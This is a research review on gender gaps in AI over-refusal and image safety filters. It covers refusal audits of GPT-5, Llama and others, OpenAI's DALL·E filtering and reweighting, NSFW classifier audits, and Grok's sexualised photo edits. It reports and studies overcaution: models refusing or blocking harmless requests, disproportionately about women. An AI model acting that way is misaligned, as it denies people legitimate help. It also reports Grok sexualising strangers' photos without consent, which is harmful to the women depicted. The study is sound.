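
In *The Geopolitics of AI Safety*, Hasan (2026) tested seven models that anyone can download on 250,951 short machine-written texts about 13 groups. Roughly half the texts were toxic, and the rest were harmless. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

A group could have a high refusal rate simply because more of the prompts about it were toxic. To prevent this, Hasan calculated an adjusted rate for each group:

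adjusted rate = (share of harmless prompts × refusal rate on harmless prompts) + (share of toxic prompts × refusal rate on toxic prompts)

The two shares are for the whole dataset, so they are the same for every group. The table shows the adjusted rates for women and for the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model (origin) | Women | Highest group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (US) | 18.23% | Jewish, 36.16% | Mental disability, 15.15% |
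| Falcon3 7B (UAE) | 10.74% | Jewish, 29.63% | Mental disability, 5.04% |
| Airavata 7B (India) | 5.83% | Jewish, 9.74% | Mental disability, 3.63% |
| Gemma 2 9B (US) | 0.78% | Jewish, 1.96% | Physical disability, 0.68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (China) | 0.09% | Asian, 0.19% | Mental disability, 0.01% |
| Mistral 7B (Europe) | 0.06% | Women and Mexican, 0.06% | Mental disability, 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (China) | 0.05% | Physical disability, 0.09% | Latino, 0.01% |

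Among the models that refused often, refusal rates for prompts about women were relatively low, ranking tenth of the 13 groups for Llama and eleventh for Falcon. Llama refused 11.39% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, 8.24% of those about Latinos and 1.59% of those about Native Americans. Hasan shows the refusal rate for harmless prompts about women only in a chart. More importantly, men were not one of the 13 groups, so these figures can't be used to compare women with men.

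Hasan also tested harmless unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma refused 13.33% of the 2,363 sentences in the gender category, while the next-highest model refused 2.54%. Hasan thinks Google's safety training made Gemma too cautious about gender. But in the example Hasan prints, the prompt is half a sentence about the actor Jacob Zachar, and Gemma sensibly asks for the other half, with no sign that gender was the problem. If many of the 13.33% were like this, the judging model counted requests for clarification as refusals.

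### GPT-5 and unfinished sentences about women

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026). The researchers gave 15 versions of OpenAI's models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, sentence openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", and the same openings about men and about people in general. Each version produced 10,000 completions for each group, 450,000 in total.

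Without a system prompt (background instructions from the developer), GPT-5 refused 1,152 of the 10,000 prompts about women and 59 of the 10,000 about men. The gap is about 11 percentage points, and the rate for women is almost 20 times the rate for men.

It is hard to tell how many of these refusals were over-refusals, because some openings, such as "Women can", are harmless, while others, such as "Why are women so", invite a stereotype. Wyer and colleagues chose the openings because even GPT-2, which could only continue a text, could respond to them. They warn that such openings provoke stereotypes more readily than ordinary questions do, so the rates don't show how often a typical user would get a refusal. Like Balestri, they also repeated the same wordings many times, so the results are less informative than the same number of results from varied wordings would be.

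GPT-5 explained most of its refusals. It named gender discrimination as the likely harm in 58.4% of the 967 explanations about women (about 565) and 37.9% of the 29 about men (11). The ratio of those counts is about 51 to 1. Wyer and colleagues write that GPT-5 expected to produce discriminatory content about women at a rate 33 times higher than about men. But 33 is the ratio of all the explanations, 967 to 29, and many of them don't mention discrimination.

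In its explanations, GPT-5 typically called the prompts about women "discriminatory", "sexist" or "demeaning", so it was apparently avoiding stereotypes rather than sexual exploitation. Inclusivity training, which Fulgu and Capraro blamed for biases in earlier GPT models, is a more likely cause than the laws on intimate images.

People who use GPT-5 through a finished product may also see a smaller gap, because products normally have a system prompt. Adding one reduced other differences in the experiment. For example, completions about women mentioned men more often than completions about men mentioned women, and adding a system prompt reduced that difference from 40.9 to 8.8 percentage points.

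Wyer and colleagues argue that safety training removes the kinds of harm that standard tests detect, while unequal treatment continues in forms the tests miss. They call this broader pattern "harm laundering". Topics involving rape were common in the early models' text about women and had disappeared by GPT-4. But GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women, which Wyer and colleagues regard as erasing a women's health problem from text about women.

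A simpler explanation for the breast cancer result is that men getting breast cancer surprises many people and so is worth writing down, while the same statement about women is obvious. The study's human reviewers also only partly supported the broader argument. They read completions that one classifier had flagged as sexist and another had scored as clean, and agreed that the text was demeaning or stereotyped in 76.9% of cases for GPT-2, none for GPT-4 and 8.3% for GPT-5. By that measure, much of the sexism really did disappear. The refusal gap is a simple count, so it doesn't depend on the argument about laundering.

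### The gender of the user or persona

Researchers usually test the effect of the user's gender by giving the model a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. These studies are weaker evidence for the claim because it concerns requests about women.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* found almost no difference in refusal rates between the personas of women and men. The researchers gave 16 downloadable models about 127,000 harmless prompts each, with 15 personas. The models had to judge the logic, politeness or offensiveness of a text. On average, they refused 4.53% of the time with a woman's persona and 4.32% with a man's. The rates were 8.43% for a transgender woman, 8.28% for a transgender man and 14.67% for a Black person.

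The task affected refusal rates far more than whether the persona was a woman or a man. Refusal rates averaged 1.37% on the logic task and 14.68% on the offensiveness task. Newer models mostly refused less, with some exceptions. Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of prompts on the offensiveness task, while the older Gemma 7B refused 0.19%. A study's conclusion about over-refusal could therefore depend heavily on which model it tested.

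Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal as Silence*, asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, to classify people in pictures as male or female. They varied only the persona, which was male, female, non-binary or transgender. GPT-4V refused this harmless task significantly more often with the transgender and non-binary personas. The task itself may be part of the reason, since it is awkward to ask someone who identifies as neither male nor female to sort everyone into those two genders.

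Such refusals can also distort research. *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, describes how social scientists use AI to label gender and emotion in large collections of images. If the model refuses some researchers more than others, their data will have different gaps.

Only one of these persona studies found a clear difference between female and male personas. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) told four Chinese models to speak like a particular person, often a historical or contemporary figure. Six versions of the prompt then asked for a generic, good, bad, negative, harmful or toxic statement about one of 240 social groups. The researchers sent every combination three times, collected more than 1.4 million answers, and counted a refusal only if the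 model refused all three times. The table lists the prompt versions for which the models refused female personas significantly more often than male ones.

| Model | Versions with more refusals for female personas |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | Bad, negative, harmful, toxic |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Bad, negative, toxic |
| Hunyuan-Standard | Generic, harmful, toxic |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Harmful |

Refusal rates differed significantly by gender in 11 of 24 comparisons, and were higher for female personas each time. Only Hunyuan's generic prompt was clearly harmless in those comparisons, so most of these results concern safeguards applied unevenly by gender.

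The female and male personas were also different characters, so they differed in more than gender. Historical dictators, presumably mostly men, lowered Qwen's refusal rate more than other kinds of persona did. If the male characters were harsher on average, the models may have refused less because they were imitating harsh people. All four models played the same characters and would share this bias, so the agreement among the 11 results is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training data may associate women with caution and empathy.

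### Refusals that bias tests leave out

Many tests of gender bias discard refusals and score only the text a model writes, so they don't measure whether it refuses requests about one gender more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers all 100 requests about men and writes something sexist in 10 of the answers. It refuses 50 of 100 requests about women and writes something sexist in 5 of the other 50. If researchers discard the refusals, the rate of sexist answers is 10% for both genders and the model looks fair. If they count the refusals as harmless answers, the rate for women falls to 5% and the model seems to treat women better, even though it refused half the requests about them.

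Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem using nationality in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small models about social situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Some of Llama's refusals may reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea, but the experiment mainly tested the scoring tools.

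None of the seven tools Kashif and colleagues tried detected the difference in refusals. One word list scored the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as high for biased language as the answers about Americans. Adding the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, so the bias against North Koreans appeared smaller even though Llama refused more often for them. Another word list seemed to register the refusals, but only because it contained "can" and the software had split "I can't" into "can" and "t". Language models used as judges did little better. They were given one answer at a time, so they could not compare how often Llama had refused for each group.

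Small errors in counting refusals can distort the results. In a second set of prompts, Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones. A search that matched only straight apostrophes missed 20 refusals containing "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which lowered the measured ratio to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend that researchers report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias scores, and separately count answers that begin with a disclaimer.

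Models often refuse to answer bias tests that ask them to judge people in photos, such as whether someone is a CEO or a secretary. Hirota, Boone and colleagues tried 300 prompts from each of four such tests in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Refusing to guess a stranger's job from their face is reasonable, but it leaves too few answers to learn much about bias.

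Hirota and colleagues therefore attached a photo as if it showed the user, and asked for something unrelated to it, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused, and all 20 models in the main test gave different answers to women and men. Characters were more often mechanics in stories for men and nurses in stories for women. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.53 for gender bias in stories and the worst model scored 48.03. GPT-5 was less biased than most, but its refusals on the older tests did not mean it was unbiased.

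In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for political arguments aimed at a female or a male audience. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so often that the researchers left them out of this part of the study, so its results cover only the other ten models. The prompts were mostly harmless, but the three models may have refused because the task was targeted political persuasion, not because of the audience's gender.

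Wyer and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-5. When they excluded the refusals, the average sexism score for text about women rose by only 0.003. A reader could not tell from that score that GPT-5 refused women-related prompts almost 20 times as often.

### How large the gap is and what remains untested

The studies that compare women and men, or could have done so, give very different results:

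| Study | Whose gender varied | Prompts | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Target of the prompt | Harmful | No significant gender differences in GPT-4o; Llama and Gemini complied more often for both than for transgender people |
| Hasan | Target of the prompt | Harmful and harmless | Men not among the 13 groups |
| Wyer and colleagues | Subject of the sentence | Openings that may invite stereotypes | GPT-5 refused 11.52% for women, 0.59% for men |
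| *No for Some, Yes for Others* | Persona | Harmless | 4.53% for women, 4.32% for men |
| Liu and colleagues | Persona | Mostly negative | More refusals for women in 11 of 24 comparisons |

The direction of the gap is fairly consistent, since none of these studies found significantly more refusals for men, but its size varies widely. The gap for GPT-5 is more than 50 times the average gap in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, although GPT-5's gap concerns the subject of a prompt and the other concerns a persona. GPT-5's gap is also the only large one here for prompts that were at least partly harmless and directly about women and men. It is good evidence that such a gap can exist in a recent model, but one model and one style of prompt are not enough to show that the gap is general.

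None of the studies tests whether the law caused a gap. Hasan argues that a model's safety behaviour depends on where its developer is based, but Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, and Llama refused prompts about women more than 20 times as often as Gemma did. Anyone can also download these models and run them in another country, so their origin is a poor measure of legal pressure. The four Chinese companies have the same legal duty to prevent sex discrimination, yet Qwen showed a significant gap for four kinds of prompt and Ernie for only one. Wyer and colleagues cover several generations of OpenAI models, but a refusal gap in GPT-5 alone can't show whether the difference grew as laws became stricter.

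Sexual content is the most important omission. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an expanded version of Hasan's audit, includes 3,917 prompts in a sexual category but does not divide them by gender. Researchers could rewrite the suitable ones as pairs that differ only in whether they mention a woman or a man. With about 1,100 different prompts for each gender, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between refusal rates of 2% and 4%. This would test the claim much better than even a much larger set of prompts about insults or unfinished sentences.

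## Image filters and what they remove

Researchers can test the claim's third link, that the mechanisms treat the genders unequally, more directly with image filters than with refusals of text requests. A filter scores every picture, so researchers can count how many harmless pictures of women and of men it removes. In 2022, while preparing DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two image models that differed only in whether their training data had been filtered. This is still the clearest controlled test of what such a filter does to pictures of women.

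### Two models and one set of filters

OpenAI wanted to remove sexual and graphically violent pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. For each category, its engineers wrote a definition, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifiers by having people label difficult pictures. To reduce false positives, they set the threshold so low that a classifier flagged nearly every bad picture along with many harmless ones, and had people separate the two. To find bad pictures that a classifier missed, they trained hundreds of versions of it, noted which bad pictures these tended to get wrong, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones.

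Even so, the final filters removed many harmless pictures. To test their effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, its earlier image generator, one on all the data and the other on only the filtered data. The filtered model produced fewer explicit images, as intended. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered model drew almost only men. Because the models differed only in their training data, the filtering must have caused the difference.

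The filters examined only pictures, but OpenAI could use each picture's caption to compare how often certain words appeared before and after filtering. "Woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often, but these drops combine the effects of the sexual and violence filters. If the violent pictures showed mostly men, which seems likely, the sexual filter alone produced a gap larger than 8 percentage points.

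The bias appeared when the prompt left the gender open. The experiment did not measure refusals, and a user who asked the filtered model for a female chief executive might well have got one. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called the result of the filtering "another kind of harm to women: erasure", and noted that OpenAI had filtered out sexual content partly because it disproportionately harms women.

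### Why the average loss can't explain the chief executives

The loss of captions was too small to produce a nearly all-male set of chief executives by itself. If a dataset had 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, filtering would leave 43 of women (50 × 0.86) and 47 of men (50 × 0.94). Women's share would fall from 50% to about 48%, a change hardly anyone would notice in a generator's output.

Even if most of the pictures already showed men, filtering would lower women's share only slightly. If women appeared in 30% of the pictures of chief executives before filtering, the same losses would reduce their share to about 28%. To reduce it to 5%, the filters would have had to remove about 88% of the pictures of female executives and only 6% of those of men.

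The filters may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of pictures than of pictures overall. For example, stock photos of "businesswomen" might be more sexualised than those of businessmen, and so more likely to be removed. OpenAI checked only a handful of words, and the figures for "woman" and "man" don't measure how many pictures of women in a particular job were removed.

Image models can also exaggerate a majority in their data. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with US workforce figures for 365 occupations. In occupations where most workers are men, the models almost always drew an even larger share of men. Such a model could turn a slightly larger male majority in its data into a much larger one in its pictures. Both effects probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't publish counts for the "ceo" pictures,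 so it is impossible to tell how much each one mattered.

### Repairing the data by reweighting

OpenAI first tried to correct the imbalance without loosening the filters. It explains the method with a dataset of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice in training makes the model learn as if the two animals were equally common again.

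Real pictures don't fall into two neat groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate a weight for each one. The classifier saw equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had to guess which dataset each came from. The weight was:

weight = P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image)

The numerator is the probability that a picture with this content came from the unfiltered dataset, and the denominator is the probability that it came from the filtered one. If the first is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the weight is 4, because such pictures are four times as common in the unfiltered data. If both are 0.5, the weight is 1 and the weighting has no effect.

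With the caption figures, a classifier that recognised only gender would give pictures of women a weight of about 1.16 (1/0.86) and pictures of men about 1.06 (1/0.94). The 43 remaining pictures of women would then count as 50, as would the 47 remaining pictures of men.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A very powerful one could learn the filters' exact rule. It would then give every remaining picture the same weight, because the filters had increased each one's share of the dataset by the same factor, and this would leave the imbalance in place. A simpler classifier detects only broad kinds of pictures that the filters have thinned out, and gives more weight to those that are left. OpenAI built its classifier on a small version of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text.

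After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI also repeated the word count. Its post lists the new reductions for "man" and "woman" as 1% and −1%, and the old ones as 14% and 6%, but OpenAI had earlier reported the old figures the other way round. The new figures are probably swapped too, which would mean "woman" ended up 1% less frequent than before filtering and "man" 1% more frequent. In either order, the difference between the two reductions fell from 8 points to 2.

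This is encouraging, because a company can filter strictly and still correct most of the imbalance in numbers. But if a filter deleted every picture of breastfeeding, reweighting couldn't restore that content, because there would be no pictures left to give extra weight to. OpenAI also aimed only to undo the effect of the filters, so a fully repaired model would still draw more male than female chief executives, as the unfiltered model had.

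### DALL·E 3's narrower filters

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI reduced the bias against women by changing the filters themselves. It made its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures less strict and added specific ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation. The change let more pictures into the training data. OpenAI describes it as having "lowered the threshold", which is confusing because lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a picture would normally remove more.

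With more sexual material in the data, the later checks mattered more. OpenAI built a new classifier to check generated pictures for "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual content. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training pictures according to whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. This produced many wrong labels, because a suspicious prompt can lead to a harmless picture. OpenAI then checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off for scores from a Microsoft image tool, and used those scores to correct the labels.

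The classifier also overlooked small offensive areas in otherwise harmless pictures. To teach it to look for them, OpenAI pasted racy pictures onto harmless ones so that they covered a fifth of the area. It also pasted harmless pictures onto other harmless ones in the same way, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to flag anything with a pasted rectangle. The table shows how the classifier improved. The last column gives results on 64 difficult pictures, many with small offensive areas.

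| Stage of development | Racy pictures caught | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | Difficult pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 88.9% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| Corrected labels | 87.4% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| More corrected data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 48.4% |
| Pasted pictures and three crops per image | 88.1% | 10.4% | 78.1% |

OpenAI cut false positives by more than half while catching almost the same share of racy pictures in the main test and far more of the difficult ones. A company can therefore sometimes improve safety without more over-refusal by improving its labels, although this takes more work than moving a threshold. OpenAI did not report false positives separately for women and men, so the effect on the gender gap is unknown.

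An early version of DALL·E 3 also produced suggestive pictures when nobody had asked for them. Prompts that could cause this included one describing a person enjoying a picnic in the park and another describing a shocked woman with her mouth open and her arms folded. OpenAI saw the problem with both genders, but particularly with women. To fix it, OpenAI had DALL·E 3 run the prompt again whenever the classifier flagged a picture, using the classifier's score to steer the new picture away from racy content. On prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, the share of racy results fell to 0.7%.

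Redrawing is better for the user than a refusal, but as with the "thinking" mode in Images 2.0, a count of refusals would miss any gender gap in redrawing. Some harmless requests might also still fail, such as one for an illustration in a leaflet on breast examinations, because OpenAI listed nudity in a medical context among the harmful results of its early versions.

The newer generator did not consistently leave women out. OpenAI found that, by default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to make the people more varied. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) also found that OpenAI's results favoured women over men. Yet in OpenAI's March 2025 test, 86% of the people drawn were men. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. None of these results isolates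 the effect of the filters the way OpenAI's 2022 experiment did.

### The same threshold for women and men

A larger invented example shows how the gender gap changes as a filter becomes stricter. A classifier scores 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 1,000 of men from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks every picture that scores above a threshold, which is the same for both groups. The men's scores form a bell curve around an average of 0.25 and the women's around 0.40, both with a standard deviation of 0.15.

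| Threshold | Harmless pictures of men blocked | Harmless pictures of women blocked | Women's rate compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 23 | 17 times |
| 0.6 | 10 | 91 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 48 | 252 | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 369 | 748 | 2 times |

As the filter becomes stricter, the gap grows from about 2 to 38 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 17 to 2. The strictest filter would look the fairest in a study that reported only the ratio, even though that filter wrongly blocked three-quarters of the pictures of women. If legal pressure led a company to lower its threshold, the number of women affected could rise sharply even as the ratio fell.

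The company could set a higher threshold for pictures of women, but the filter would then miss more of the sexual ones. Suppose that sexual pictures of both genders score 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches about 98% of them. If the threshold for men stayed at 0.6, the company would have to raise the threshold for women to 0.75 to make the false positives equal, and the filter would catch only about 69% of the sexual pictures of women. Women are the main victims of sexual deepfakes, so the reduction in false positives would not justify missing these pictures. The system would also have to infer the gender of everyone pictured. A better remedy is to retrain the classifier so that harmless pictures of women score lower.

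### Tests of real classifiers

The Guardian's *'There is no standard'* (February 2023) reported that commercial AI tools rated photos of women as more sexually suggestive than those of men, especially when the photos showed nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. Social media platforms use such tools to decide which pictures to suppress. The Story Exchange's *New Investigation Reveals AI Tools Are Sexualizing Women's Bodies in Photos* (2023) describes a photo of a pregnant woman's belly that Microsoft's tool scored at 90% for sexual suggestiveness.

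The journalists also tried photos of breast examinations from the US National Cancer Institute. According to Al Bawaba, Google's tool gave one of them its highest score for raciness, Microsoft's labeled it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as "explicit nudity". Amazon's label is less of a mistake than the other two, because a breast examination involves nudity but isn't sexual, and a platform that banned all nudity would want to detect such photos.

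These examples don't show how often the tools made mistakes, but similar mistakes could affect image generators. OpenAI used scores from a Microsoft tool to correct the labels for DALL·E 3's classifier. If that tool rated women as racier than men, OpenAI could have passed the bias on to its own filter, although its manual check may have removed some of it.

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers on two collections of photos that they treated as entirely harmless. NSFW stands for "not safe for work", a common label for sexual or otherwise offensive content. One collection contained 11,106 photos gathered automatically from the web, and the other contained 11,628 photos of everyday scenes. People had labelled the apparent gender of everyone in the photos. The table shows how many photos each classifier wrongly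 flagged.

| Classifier | Web photos, women | Web photos, men | Everyday photos, women | Everyday photos, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

In the worst case, the classifier flagged women's photos 28 times as often as men's. LAION, a German organisation that publishes training data, offered this classifier to people who wanted to filter its pictures themselves. But of the three classifiers, Leu and colleagues identify only CLIP-distance as the safety checker of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP-distance had the smallest relative gap between women and men, and practically none on everyday photos.

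The researchers also examined which parts of a photo led to a mistake. All three classifiers tended to react to women's faces, CLIP-classifier most strongly. In one photo it focused on a woman's face although a man with much more bare skin stood beside her. Many of the few men it flagged had features that people associate with femininity. CLIP-distance also mistakenly flagged things such as sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. It compares each picture with 17 undisclosed concepts, some of which probably describe similar shapes.

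The study's weakness is that it didn't match the photos of women with those of men. The web collection may have contained more women in revealing clothes or suggestive poses, and some of the flagged photos did have a more sexual tone. Younger people also triggered more false positives than older ones, so part of the gender gap could come from age if the women were younger on average. A company would need pictures of women and men of the same age, in the same clothes and pose, to measure the effect of gender alone.

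A newer test of the same web photos, *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026), compared older classifiers with models that can explain their decisions in words. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. If the women's photos had simply been more sexual, all four models should have been stricter with women, so the photos are unlikely to explain everything. The direction of the gap depends at least partly on the model. Models that gave reasons weren't consistently fairer, but their explanations make it easier for people to check individual decisions.

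Art is a harder test because the pictures do contain nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes and counted each "unsafe" label as a mistake. Two of them made this mistake significantly more often with works that showed women. A filter might also block a user's request for a picture in the style of a classical nude, but this is an over-refusal only if the company allows nudity in art.

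### Sexualised pictures that nobody asked for

Companies have good reason to filter, because image models trained on unfiltered web data can sexualise women and girls even when the prompt is not sexual. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave two generators short, non-sexual prompts for a girl or boy of a stated age. A detector classed up to 73% of one generator's pictures of girls as sexualised, and up to 42% of those from the other, Stable Diffusion. For boys, the figure never exceeded 9%. A company that released such a model without filters would risk producing seriously harmful and illegal material for users who had not asked for it.

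The detector might have been biased against girls, as the audits of classifiers suggest, so Wolfe and colleagues had two researchers independently label 200 of the pictures. The researchers' labels agreed well with the detector's, and both researchers called more pictures sexualised than the detector did. The difference between girls and boys was therefore probably real.

The same study found a bias in CLIP, which many image generators and filters use. It tested how closely nine versions of CLIP matched ordinary photos of professionals with descriptions of their profession and with descriptions such as "person to kiss". Photos of women leaned more towards the second kind of description than photos of men did, and the difference was significant in eight versions for business, seven for medicine and three for science. In another test, a captioning system built on CLIP used words for emotions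 less than half as often for photos of partly undressed women as for photos of the same women dressed and showing the same emotions. This resembles one of the features on Nussbaum's list, treating someone as a thing whose feelings need not count. That test used only photos of women, so it can't show whether the system would have treated shirtless men differently.

CLIP's bias could help explain why sexualised pictures and the filters meant to block them both affect women more. A generator that associates women with sex will produce more sexualised pictures of them, and a filter built on the same associations may also flag harmless pictures of them as sexual. DALL·E 3's output classifier used CLIP to interpret pictures, and so did two of the three classifiers that Leu and colleagues tested. Those two used the same size of CLIP model, yet their gender gaps in web photos were about 18 points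 and 1.4 points. The examples, labels and thresholds that engineers add to CLIP must therefore also affect how a filter treats women.

The training data is an older source of the same bias. *Large image datasets* (2020) examined ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes that researchers have used for many image models. Young women dominated most of the classes that scored highest for sexual content. The bikini class averaged 0.859 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a filter that blocked everything above 0.7 would block the average bikini photo. But the class also contained 24 confirmed voyeur pictures taken on beaches, so a high score for swimwear can be either a false positive or a useful warning.

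Studies of newer generators disagree about how far the problem persists. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reported that pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 repeatedly showed women with exposed skin. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated how unsuitable for work generated pictures were. They rated pictures of women from neutral prompts as significantly less unsuitable than pictures of men from positive or negative prompts, and negative wording raised the ratings for both genders. One of the study's models was trained only on pictures marked as safe, so filtering may have contributed to the lower ratings.

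Filters can also miss the harm they are meant to prevent. Tranchese (2026) argues in *What counts as harm* that moderation tools reflect "male-centred definitions of harm" and are poorly equipped to recognise misogynistic violence. Changing a classifier's threshold would not solve that problem, because the classifier would still apply the same definition of harm.

### Refusals of harmless image requests since 2025

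Tests of complete image generators show that over-refusal of sexual-looking prompts is common, but not that it is necessary for safety. Cheng and colleagues paired harmless prompts with harmful ones, and the results for sexual content differed greatly between products:

| Image generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
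| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT website | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Google's Imagen 3 refused almost twice as many harmless prompts as DALL·E 3 on the ChatGPT website, yet both refused every harmful one. The researchers had set FLUX to its strictest level, so its default settings might do better. DALL·E 3 was much stricter on the website than in its other version, but the two differed by only 2.5 points on sexual content. Most of the website's extra strictness concerned other subjects, above all privacy.

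Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword the harmless prompts. For sexual content, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7% on the ChatGPT website, but only from 68% to 50.5% for Imagen 3. About a third of the reworded prompts changed meaning. Users can therefore avoid some false positives by rewording their prompts, but the new prompt may describe a different picture.

The researchers didn't divide their results by gender. Other recent studies point to kinds of caution that have little to do with women's bodies. *CuRe* (2025) tested prompts about different cultures. DALL·E 3 produced 97.63% of the requested pictures of food but only 33.5% of those in the category "People", while the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.82% of the "People" pictures. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image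 2. Nano Banana 2 refused most often when a prompt concerned race (44%) or religion (29.9%). The neutral prompts it refused three times out of three included one about "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which *IMPLICIT-Bench* classed under race.

GPT Image 2 still made mistakes, such as refusing to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) calls such filters "overzealous". Lists of forbidden words in earlier products had caused problems that were more obviously gendered. The Intercept (2023) reported that DALL·E 2 and Midjourney blocked words connected with women's bodies and health, including "abortion".

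Some blanket rules affect both genders. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* examined AI-generated portraits of patients with 14 diseases, including prostate cancer and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It excluded the generators from OpenAI, Google and Stability AI because company guidelines prohibited all pictures of patients.

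## What happened in products: Grok, image generators and users' reports

At the start of January 2026, Grok would edit photos of strangers to show them in bikinis for anyone who asked. Two weeks later, after regulators on three continents had threatened its owner, it was refusing many of these requests. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after experiment on how legal pressure changes an AI product's refusals. It is much weaker evidence on whether Grok treats requests about women and men differently, because nobody sent it the same requests about both before and after the change. The evidence that other products block harmless requests about women is even weaker and consists mostly of user complaints.

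### How many images Grok made

On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit pictures with Grok. A user could reply to someone else's photo and tell Grok what to change, and Grok would post the result publicly. The person who had posted the photo didn't have to agree. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

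Several groups tried to count Grok's sexualised images. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to label 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand. For the New York Times's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample and scaled up the result, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's output for 24 hours, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Live Coverage*. *Grok’d*, from the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined users' requests rather than Grok's images.

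| Count | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of these showed women |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, scaled up to 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 images, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of women, men or children |
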